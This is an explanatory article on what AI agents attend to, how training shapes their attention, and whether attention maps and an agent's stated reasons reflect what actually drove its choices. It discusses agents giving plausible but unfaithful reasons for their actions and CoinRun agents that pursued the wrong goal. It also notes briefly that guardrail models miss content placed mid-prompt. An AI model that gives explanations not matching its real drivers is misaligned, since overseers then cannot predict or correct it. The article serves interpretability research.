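# What AI agents attend to, look up and ignore, and whether their stated reasons match what drives them

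## What does it mean for an AI agent to attend to, query or ignore something?

An AI agent is a learned system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. For example, a neural network that plays a video game receives the screen image and picks a button. A large language model (a network trained to continue text) is also an agent if it can run searches, open web pages and fill in forms. Agents typically receive more information than they use, and many can look up more. Language-model agents also write explanations of their actions. Researchers therefore ask which information determined an action, and whether the agent's explanation names it. Both questions depend on what "attention" means, and the word has at least three meanings in this area.

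### The agent loop

Consider a shopping agent with the instruction to buy an electric kettle. Two product pages are open in separate browser tabs. Kettle A costs $40 and has an average rating of 4.6 out of 5; kettle B costs $30 and has a rating of 4.3. Each page has a link to customer reviews, which the agent has not yet opened. (The kettles and all their numbers serve only as illustration.)

Researchers build test shops much like this one. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues gave language-model agents two product pages in different tabs and ended each trial when the agent put a product in the cart or had taken ten actions. *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (2024) describes a shop whose product pages have buttons labelled "Description", "Features", "Reviews" and "Buy Now", so reading the reviews is an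 action, just as buying is.

At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, here the text of the visible page, and chooses an action $a_t$, such as scrolling, switching tabs, opening the reviews or adding a kettle to the cart. The action changes the state of the environment, and the new state produces the next observation. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the learned mapping from what the agent has observed to the probabilities of its actions:

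$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

For instance, on the page for kettle A, the policy might assign a probability of 0.5 to opening the reviews, 0.3 to switching tabs and 0.2 to buying at once. After the agent acts, the loop starts again with a longer history $h$.

The agent's internal state, the numbers the network computes from the history, comes between observation and action. In a language-model agent, a surrounding program turns the history into a prompt, calls the model and carries out the action the model writes. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this program the harness. The harness can greatly affect what information the agent has. The agents in Cherep and colleagues' study received only the page elements inside the visible window and had to scroll for the rest. They also wrote a thought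 and a short memory note before each action, and these notes remained available at later steps.

An observation therefore differs from the state of the environment. *DeepShop* (2025), a test set for shopping agents, treats web shopping as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which the next state depends on the current state and the action, and the agent's observations reflect the state only in part. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same model for a simulated shop. The agent must open a separate page to read a product's full description, and it never receives the list of product attributes that the environment uses to score the purchase. In the kettle example, whether the lid of kettle A leaks is part of the state. The reviews are evidence about the lid, which the agent doesn't have until it opens the page.

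### Three meanings of attention

When people say that a shopping agent "paid attention to the reviews", they may mean that its network gave the review text a large weight, that the agent opened the review page, or that the reviews affected what it bought.

The weight is a quantity inside the network. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its attention layers update each vector by mixing in information from other tokens. To do so, a layer computes three further vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the token it is updating with the keys of the available tokens, and a closer match produces a higher score. The scores become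 weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $q$ is the query, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$. The number $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large for stable training. The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. (A "query" in this sense is a vector inside the network. It has nothing to do with the search queries that an agent may send to a website.)

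Suppose the rating, the price and the delivery date on the page for kettle A have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each additional point of score multiplies a token's weight by about 2.72 relative to the others. No finite score makes a weight exactly zero, so in terms of weights, ignoring something on the page is usually a matter of degree. Designers can make a weight zero by masking the token, which means setting its score to minus infinity. They do this in text-generating models for tokens that come later in the text.

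The price also has many attention weights rather than one. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and six layers in the part of their model that processes the input, so each token there has 48 sets of weights. Anyone who cites "the" attention weight has to specify the head, the layer and the token being updated, or explain how they averaged over them.

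The second meaning, information acquisition, covers any action the agent takes to obtain an observation, such as opening the reviews, scrolling down, running a search or asking the user a question. Unlike attention weights, these actions appear in an ordinary log of the agent's behaviour. Each one takes time or money, so whether it is worthwhile depends on its value of information, which is the expected gain in the quality of the decision.

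That leaves the effect of an input on the choice, which neither the weights nor the log records directly.

### Drivers

Drivers are defined counterfactually. A feature of the input or of the agent's internal state is a driver if changing it alone would have changed the agent's choice or the probability of that choice. For example, an agent might buy kettle A with probability 0.80. If lowering A's rating from 4.6 to 4.1 would reduce that probability to 0.35, the rating is a driver with an effect of 0.45. If changing the colour of the page header would leave the probability at 0.80, the colour is not a driver, at least for that change.

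The qualification matters because whether a feature drives a choice depends on the particular change made to it. Raising the price of kettle A by one dollar may not affect which kettle the agent buys, even if raising it by thirty dollars does.

The reference to probability also matters because a feature can influence a choice without changing the outcome. Suppose kettle A were both cheaper and better rated, and the agent would buy it with either advantage alone. Removing one advantage would not change the purchase, so a test that looked only at the final choice would find no driver. The probability of buying kettle A might still fall, say from 0.99 to 0.93, which could reveal the influence. But if the agent follows a rigid rule under which either advantage is enough, removing one won't change the probability either, and only changing both features together shows that they matter.

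An agent's actions also affect what it sees next, so one input can influence its choice in two ways. A lower rating for kettle A might sway the agent directly, or it might lead the agent to open the reviews, which then sway it. An experimenter can measure only the direct influence by changing the rating and keeping all later observations fixed, or measure both together by changing the rating and letting the agent run again from that point. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can give different answers about the same purchase.

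*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) uses the term more narrowly. It defines a "revealed driver" as the one attribute that most strongly supports the predicted option, according to a statistical model fitted to many of the agent's choices. This is an estimate of the leading driver, and the paper presents it as a reconstruction of the decision, not direct access to it. In the broader sense, a single choice can have several drivers, including some that are not attributes of the option itself.

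### How weight, acquisition and effect come apart

A large weight does not guarantee a large effect, because the output also depends on the values. In the earlier example, the weights were 0.67 for the rating, 0.24 for the price and 0.09 for the delivery date. For simplicity, we can treat each value as a single number, with positive numbers favouring kettle A. If the values are 0.1 for the rating, −2 for the price and 0.5 for the delivery date, the contributions are about 0.07, −0.49 and 0.05. The rating has nearly three times the weight of the price but contributes only about a seventh as much. Later layers may shrink or cancel even that contribution, so that editing the rating would leave the purchase unchanged. The agent also took no action to obtain the rating, since it was on the page from the start.

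An agent can also acquire information without using it. It might open the review pages of both kettles, which adds several hundred words to its prompt, and then buy kettle A, as it would have done whatever the reviewers had written. The attention weights on the review text may be close to zero throughout. The log would look like a record of careful research, and a reader could only discover that the reviews made no difference by replacing them with different ones.

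Finally, an input can affect the choice without the agent fetching it and without any obvious weight on it. Suppose the agent buys whichever kettle is in the first tab. Swapping the tabs would reverse the purchase, but no word on either page states the order, so an observer has no single token to check for a high weight. The price can also affect the choice through the vector for the product name. If an early layer gives the price some weight and copies price information into that vector, a later head that gives the name a large weight and the price almost none will still pass the information along. An observer who inspects only the later layer would miss the weight on the price in the earlier one.

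"The agent ignored the reviews" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the agent never opened the review page, in which case the page's contents cannot have driven the purchase, although the presence of the link might have. It can also mean that the agent opened the page and bought the same kettle regardless. Any problem then lies in how the agent uses information, and making the reviews easier to reach would not help. Ignoring something is not always a mistake, since an agent whose user cares only about price has little reason to read about a kettle's lid.

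### Stated reasons, faithfulness and plausibility

A stated reason is what the agent says, before or after acting, about why it acts. An agent that says "I chose kettle A because it has the higher rating" is claiming both that kettle A has the higher rating and that the rating is why it chose kettle A. In the example, kettle A does have the higher rating, but the claim about why the agent chose it is false if the order of the tabs determined the choice.

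Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason or explanation matches the actual drivers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The sentence about the rating is plausible whether or not it is faithful. Most shoppers would find "I chose kettle A because it was in the first tab" absurd, but it might be entirely faithful. Neither property depends on whether the decision was good. An agent can buy the worse kettle and accurately report why. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human ratings of explanations cannot establish faithfulness, because people who do not already know how the model reached its decision can judge only how convincing the explanation sounds.

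Faithfulness comes in degrees. Because an explanation is shorter and simpler than the process it describes, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method of explanation to fail on some inputs, and they call for graded measures instead of a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) proposes one such measure. For each concept in a question, it compares the concept's causal effect on the model's answers with the probability that the model's explanations present it as a cause. An agent can score lower by citing a rating that had no effect or by omitting a tab order that had a large one. Such measures are still indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies that make different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

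A reason written before an action can itself drive that action. The reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action is called its chain of thought. *ReAct* (2022), which describes a method of alternating written thoughts with actions, treats a thought as a step that changes nothing in the environment but becomes part of the context for whatever the model does next. We can therefore ask whether a written reason influenced the action, as well as whether it names the right features. Van Duijn and colleagues define the faithfulness of written reasoning as the degree to which it is causally responsible for the output. Suppose that an agent reads the reviews, writes "the lid of kettle A leaks, so B is better" and buys kettle B. If it would still buy kettle B after someone deleted that sentence from its context, the sentence did not affect the choice. The leaking lid may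 still have driven both the sentence and the purchase, in which case the agent named the right driver.

A reason that an agent gives after acting cannot have influenced that action. It may still be accurate if the network draws on the same information that drove the choice. But the network may instead use the record of the purchase in its context to generate a reason that would ordinarily justify such a purchase. A reason can come after the choice even within a single sentence, because a language model produces text one token at a time. In "Kettle A, because of its rating", the model has already written its choice when it begins the reason. An explanation that stays in the context can, however, influence later actions, such as whether the agent returns the kettle.

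When an agent's stated reasons don match what drives it, people who rely on those reasons will fail to predict or correct its behavior. A shopper who reads that the rating decided the purchase will expect the agent to switch to kettle B if B's rating rises above A's. If the tab order decided it instead, the shopper will be wrong, and telling the agent to give ratings less weight will have no effect. A seller who discovered the real pattern could pay for the first position while the agent kept citing ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg give a higher-stakes example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to question it.

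## How does training decide which inputs an agent attends to?

Training rarely rewards attention directly. A shopping agent may receive a reward for buying the right kettle, and a language model in training receives an error signal based on how well it predicted the next token. Neither signal specifies which words should carry weight. These signals change the attention weights only through their effect on the output, so an input gains weight if attending to it went together with success during training, and it may not be the input the designers had in mind.

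The attention formula from the previous section makes this precise. Write $o = \sum_i w_i v_i$ for the output of an attention layer, and let $g$ be the gradient of the training objective $J$ with respect to $o$, meaning the direction in which a small change of $o$ would improve $J$ fastest. Differentiating gives the push that each score receives:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i} = w_i \, g \cdot (v_i - o)$$

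Training raises an input's score when the input's value points further in the useful direction than the current blend. In the kettle example, the rating, price and delivery date had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and values of 0.1, −2 and 0.5, giving a blend of about −0.38. Suppose kettle A was the right purchase, so that a higher output is better and $g = 1$. Training then pushes the rating's score by about 0.32, the price's by −0.40 and the delivery date's by 0.08. The delivery date's score rises a little, although the date may have nothing to do with why A was better. Over many purchases, such pushes cancel out if the link was a coincidence but add up if it holds throughout the training data.

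The push is also multiplied by $w_i$, so an input whose weight is close to zero receives almost no push. A network can therefore be slow to learn to use an input it already ignores.

### Hard attention

The formula applies when a network blends all its inputs. In hard attention, the agent instead picks one place to look and receives little or nothing from elsewhere. Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) built such an agent for images in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*. At each step, a sensor cuts out a small patch around a chosen point, sharp in the middle and coarser further out. A recurrent network combines this glimpse with the earlier ones in an internal state that it carries from step to step. The agent uses that state to choose where to look next and what action to take, such as naming the digit in the picture.

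Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each parameter of a network affected the result, cannot pass through the choice of location. A glimpse at the top left corner reveals nothing about what a glimpse at the centre would have done for the answer. Mnih and colleagues therefore used a policy gradient, which learns from trial and error. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and an average over the batch determines how to adjust its parameters $\theta$:

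$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \operatorname{mean}\Big[\sum_t (R_t - b_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

Here $a_t$ is what the agent did at step $t$ of an episode, including where it looked, and $h_t$ is the history up to that point. $R_t$ is the reward that followed, and the baseline $b_t$ is a learned estimate of the expected reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is the change in parameters that makes the chosen action more likely. Multiplying it by $R_t - b_t$ makes the action more likely if the reward that followed was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower.

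Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.6 and names the digit correctly, which earns 1. Every glimpse in that episode then becomes more likely in proportion to 0.4, including one that landed on blank background. A wrong answer, which earns 0, would have made every glimpse less likely in proportion to 0.6, including the useful ones. Training therefore has to average over many episodes to separate good glimpses from bad. *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (2019) describes gradient estimates made this way as having high variance. Mnih and colleagues limited the problem by training the digit-naming part directly on the correct labels and using the policy gradient only for the choice of location.

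The agent learned to look in useful places. With one random glimpse of a handwritten digit, it misclassified 42.85% of test images. With six glimpses, the error rate fell to 1.29%, about the same as the 1.35% of a network that received the whole image. The advantage was larger on images containing fragments of other digits. On the largest of these, the agent had an error rate of 10.83% with eight glimpses, against 16.51% for a convolutional network (the usual design for images) that processed every pixel. In a simple game that rewarded only catching a falling ball, the best agent caught it about 85% of the time and learned to follow the ball with its glimpses.

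### Soft attention

A soft attention mechanism gives every location some weight, which makes the whole calculation smooth. Backpropagation can then compute how a little more weight on each location would have changed the result, without trying the locations one by one. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) used this approach for agents that play Atari games.

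Their agent turns each frame into a grid of locations, each with a key and a value. A recurrent network produces four queries from its state at the previous time step, so the queries reflect the game so far and do not depend directly on the new frame. Each query produces a map of weights over the grid, and the weighted values are combined into one short vector. The recurrent network receives only these four vectors, the queries, and the last action and reward, so anything in the frame that gets almost no weight can have almost no effect on the action.

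The agent gets reward only from playing the game. It has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training signals from both pass back through the attention maps. Mott and colleagues found that most of the attention weight went to the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score display. The score display doesn't affect the game, but it helps the critic estimate future reward. In Space Invaders, the agent attended to spots on either side of its ship, and when a bullet crossed one, the agent moved the other way.

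This kind of attention did not reduce the agent's performance. Across 57 games, its median score was 407.1% on a scale where human performance is 100%, compared with 284.5% and 45.0% for two agents without the bottleneck. On seven games, the median fell from 541.1% to 274.7% when the researchers replaced the agent's queries with fixed ones that did not depend on its state. The agent did better with fixed queries only on Seaquest, where enemies appear in a regular pattern.

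To check that attended objects influenced the actions, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the Seaquest screen where none ever appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the image, the shot did not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence about one object in one game, but showing whether attention weights explain choices in general would take more evidence.

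### What transformers learn to attend to

A language model learns most of its attention from predicting text. Text often repeats earlier names, numbers and phrases, so an attention head that finds the earlier occurrence and passes it on reduces the prediction error. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found such heads in every model family it examined, using a test in which the model has to repeat a short sentence hidden in a long text. When developers had trained a model further, on longer texts or on chat, the new version used the same retrieval heads as the original. This suggests that training a model to work as an agent builds on attention patterns it already learned from predicting text.

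Other heads put much of their weight on the first few tokens of the text, whatever those tokens are. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) credits the discovery of these "attention sinks" to Xiao and colleagues in 2024. The usual explanation is that the softmax function forces a head's weights to add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to that head. It tends to go to the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. When an agent reads a shopping page, a large weight on the first word of the prompt may therefore mean only that the head found nothing relevant.

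Designers can remove the need for a sink. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes adding a learned number $z'$ for each head to the bottom of the softmax formula:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j} + e^{z'}}$$

With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the kettle page and $z' = 5$, the three weights add up to about 0.07. Their proportions stay the same, but the head adds very little to the output. Another remedy is to multiply a layer's output by learned gates that can close. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that gating reduced the share of attention on the first token from 47% to under 5% in experiments by Qiu and colleagues, and that the developers of Qwen3-Next adopted it. A claim about how much attention one model design gives to the first token may therefore not hold for another.

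### Position in long contexts

How well a model uses a piece of text depends partly on where the text appears in the input. Liu and colleagues named the best-known pattern "lost in the middle". Models did best when the relevant information was near the beginning or end of a long input, and much worse when it was in between. Newer models still show the effect, though unevenly.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine models by placing a school-level maths problem at different points in about 8,000 tokens of other text, with 50 problems per condition. When the problem was in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4% of them, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi k2.5 40%. Repeating the problem in the middle left Qwen at 4% but raised the other two to 70% and 92%. Adding a copy at the end instead brought all nine models within four percentage points of their accuracy with the problem only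 at the end. The models could evidently solve the problems, so the failure depended on placement. At 64,000 tokens, four models had a measurable drop. A copy at the end fully restored accuracy in two of them and left the other two 10 and 12 points short. These experiments moved the whole task, so the results may differ when only a fact needed for the task is moved.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) moved only the passage that contained the answer and found that accuracy varied with its position among 20 documents. When the passage stayed in first place, increasing the number of documents from 10 to 30 barely changed accuracy. This separates the effect of position from that of length, but the test used one model and 40 questions, so it can't settle which matters more in general.

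In guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, the size of the effect varies with the model and the length of the prompt. *LongGuard* (2026) compared their performance at the two ends of a prompt with that at three points in between. The average gap grew from about 7 percentage points in the shortest prompts to about 31 in much longer ones. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and PolyGuard-7B still performed well in long inputs, while two other models failed at every position. An agent built on one model might therefore miss a warning halfway down a page that an agent built on another would catch.

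One explanation is that the middle of an input is at a disadvantage before training begins. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) analyses how strongly each input position can affect the output of an untrained transformer that reads from left to right. Early tokens have many routes to the output because all later tokens can attend to them, and the last token has a direct route, but tokens in the middle have neither advantage. During the first 100 steps of training, the influence of the middle fell further relative to that of the end. The paper calls the effect a "structural inevitability", but it leaves measurements on large trained models to future work. The guardrails that coped with long inputs suggest that a built-in disadvantage need not persist in a trained model's behaviour.

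Text in a position that models use poorly can still influence them. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) criticises the practice of cutting the middle out of long inputs, whose proponents argue that models use the middle poorly. If the answer is there, cutting it removes any chance that the model will use it.

### Learned sparse attention

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's answer, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), was a small scoring module that picks the tokens the main attention may read. This module, the "lightning indexer", gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

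$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w^I_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s\right)$$

The indexer has its own queries $q^I$ and keys $k^I$ and a few heads, numbered $j$. The ReLU function replaces negative matches with zero, and the weights $w^I_{t,j}$, which depend on the current token, determine how much each head counts. The layer then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. Every other token has an attention weight of exactly zero in that layer.

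The indexer does not learn directly from prediction error. DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model, left full attention on and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to imitate it. For each token, the researchers added up the main attention weights across all heads and rescaled them into a target distribution $p_t$. The indexer minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

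$$\mathcal{L}^I = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_t \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(I_t)\right)$$

DeepSeek then switched the selection on and trained both the main model and the indexer for another 15,000 steps. The main model learned from its prediction error, while the indexer kept learning to match the main attention, now only over the tokens it had selected. The indexer therefore learns to favor the tokens that the main attention weights most heavily. If it wrongly leaves out a token, this second stage provides no target for that token's score, because the main attention never processes the token.

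This could in principle entrench blind spots, though DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance in its evaluations. The sparse model matched its predecessor on standard tests and scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long texts. Rare failures might still not show up in these average scores.

*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 among the later models that use the design. Researchers are now trying to reduce the indexer's own computation because, as *IndexCache* (2026) points out, the indexer still scans the whole preceding text at every layer. Neighbouring layers tend to select much the same tokens, so *Multi-layer Indexer* lets a layer reuse an earlier layer's selection.

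In some layers, DeepSeek-V4 merges groups of tokens into compressed entries and selects which entries to read, always adding the most recent tokens uncompressed. Other layers read all of a much more heavily compressed copy of the text. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller version, V4-Flash, 21 layers select up to 512 entries each and 20 layers read a copy compressed 128 to 1. If the price of a kettle shares an entry with 127 neighbouring tokens, that layer has no separate attention weight for the price.

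### When the wrong cue predicts reward

In all these designs, training strengthens whatever helped on the training data. If two cues always occur together in that data, the agent earns the same reward whichever one it follows. The game CoinRun is a clear example. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

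Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned the reward. Their agent had no attention layer of the kind described above, so "ignored" here means that the coin's position had little effect on what the agent did.

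Counting collected coins would have hidden this, because an agent can often get the coin in passing. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023) found that the agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to estimate how often that happens. The paper suggests that the difference may come from better dodging of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had a small effect on its behavior.

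In further tests, the critic's estimate of future reward was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin did not discernibly change it. The critic appeared to have learned to value the wall that the coin used to stand beside. To find out whether the actor had learned the same thing, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right rather than to seek the wall or the coin, so two parts of a single agent can depend on different cues.

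An agent can also learn to follow a colour rather than a position. In one maze experiment, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it was then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the learning method.

Varied training data can break the link between the cues. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and more variation improved it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. Designers can do this only for coincidences they have noticed. If the better product were always in the first tab of a shop simulator, agents would learn to buy from the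 first tab, and they would get perfect scores in that simulator.

### Rewarding the search as well as the answer

Researchers can also reward an agent for where it looks. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions about large, detailed images by zooming in on one region after another. Rewarding only the correct answer gives an agent that zoomed in on empty sky and guessed correctly as much credit as one that found and read the relevant sign.

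A single annotator searched the images for 1,104 questions while a browser tool logged mouse movements, pauses and zooms. This took about 27.6 hours. The researchers condensed each log into a short text that lists the regions the annotator inspected and what each one revealed. During training, a separate vision-language model acts as judge. It compares the agent's search with the human record for the same image and scores five aspects, among them whether the agent obtained enough evidence for its answer. The reward is

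$$R = r_{\text{out}} \cdot r_{\text{proc}}$$

where $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r_{\text{proc}}$ is the weighted average of the five scores. The agent never receives the human record itself, so it cannot copy it step by step.

Multiplying the answer reward by the search score lets training distinguish between correct attempts. The agent makes eight attempts at each question, and the training method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts are correct, a reward for the answer alone is 1 every time, so the agent learns nothing from the comparison. If the attempts also have different search scores, such as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the method can favour the best search over the worst. A wrong answer earns nothing, however closely the search resembled the annotator's.

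Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language models this way. Averaged over six test sets, accuracy was between 2.48 and 10.28 percentage points higher than with a reward for the answer alone. To find out what the human records contributed, they trained the model with the largest gain, Qwen3-VL-4B, with other kinds of guidance:

| What the reward uses to assess the search | Average accuracy |
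|---|---|
| Nothing (answer only) | 33.98% |
| Bonus for each new region | 35.72% |
| Judge without any record | 36.41% |
| Location of the final evidence | 38.61% |
| Search path written by another AI model | 39.85% |
| Human record from a different question | 28.63% |
| Human record from the same question | 44.26% |

The mismatched records are the most informative control. They come from the same annotator and have the same style, yet the agent did worse with them than with no guidance, so the benefit depends on information about where to look in the particular image. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage over the AI-written paths to the annotator's dead ends, from which the judge learns to tolerate reasonable exploration. But the model that wrote the AI paths already knew the correct answer. A model searching without the answer would also produce dead ends, and the experiments did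 not include one.

Part of the human-based reward's 10.28-point advantage is due to an earlier training step that lowered the model's accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B to use the zoom tool, and this lowered its accuracy from 40.07% to 31.36%. When they used a gentler version of this training that avoided the loss, the advantage shrank to 5.87 points.

Chen and colleagues also argue that rewarding only answers can make the search worse. On the hardest test set, this reward raised accuracy from 6.60% to 8.49%, while the judge's average score for the searches behind correct answers fell from 71.54 to 65.56. But the agent answered only seven of 106 questions correctly before and nine after, so the decline is based on very few searches. Across all six test sets, the search score hardly changed with the answer-only reward. It rose by 2.78 points with the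 human-based reward, but this is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, since the agent had trained to satisfy the same kind of judgement.

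## Do attention maps and internal signals show what drove a choice?

Researchers can record every number a network computes while it makes a choice, but no single way of reading that record shows what drove the choice. An attention map shows how much weight a layer gave each part of its input. A saliency map estimates how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. A probe tests whether the internal state contains a given piece of information. To find out whether the choice depends on that information, researchers have to change part of the internal state and check whether the choice changes too.

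### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map shades each word or part of an image according to its weight. It doesn't show the values, which also affect how much each part contributes. This is why the rating of kettle A could have nearly three times the weight of the price but contribute only about a seventh as much. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compares explanation methods, lists a remedy by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for both the weights and the size of the attended vectors.

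The map also doesn't show what an earlier layer has already copied from one word to another, such as the price into the vector for the product name. Suppose that vector is 60% name and 40% price, and the next layer gives the name a weight of 0.9 and the price 0.05. The price's total share through both routes is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.41, about eight times what the second layer's map shows. A language model has many more layers and heads, and so many more routes. Some large weights are also only attention sinks.

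### The dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, papers on language processing often presented attention maps as insight into a network's decisions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested that assumption on networks typical of the time. In these networks, a recurrent encoder processed the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, and a single attention layer combined the vectors into a weighted sum for the final decision. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

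They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and again by gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to a word would alter the output. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was about 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the average rose to about 0.65 on both.

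They then replaced the weights while leaving the word vectors alone. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network had put much of its weight on "waste". The search found weights that emphasised other words, such as "was", and gave the same prediction. But in medical notes where the network had concluded that the patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, perhaps because a few words were decisive.

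One reason the weights could matter so little is that the encoder had already spread the relevant information across the text. If every word's vector has nearly the same value $v$, then

$$\sum_i w_i v_i \approx v \sum_i w_i = v$$

whatever the weights are. The words may still have driven the prediction, but the map cannot reveal which ones.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion. They set chosen attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. In classifiers that weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, removing the highest weight did not change the decision in the large majority of texts. They also compared this with removing the weight of a random sentence. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal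 of the highest weight, so the weights carried some information.

Serrano and Smith next ranked items by attention weight or by gradient, then removed them from the top down until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the weight ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, the weight ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. Both papers therefore attribute much of the problem to the mixing of information before the attention layer.

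Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objecting that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A search over detached weights may find combinations that no trained network would produce, a possibility Jain and Wallace had acknowledged. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second set of weights with the same prediction does not refute the first, since a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

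Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They then gave these weights to a simple network that processed each word on its own. Weights that identify useful words should help this network. The adversarial weights performed poorly on the test even where training had found reliable ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention.

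*Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), summarising the reply, notes that the two sides partly disagreed about what an explanation is. Attention weights can contain useful information about words even if other weights would produce the same prediction. Later experiments found that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the task and the network. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the trained adversaries to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but they could not produce different attention on those tasks.

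*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the deletion test. In a standard recurrent network, words with low weights often mattered, but in question answering, deleting the highest-weighted words quickly changed the decision. The weights ranked importance better in a modified network trained to keep the word vectors distinct, which again suggests that mixing is the cause. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports that a later overview of the debate also found that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

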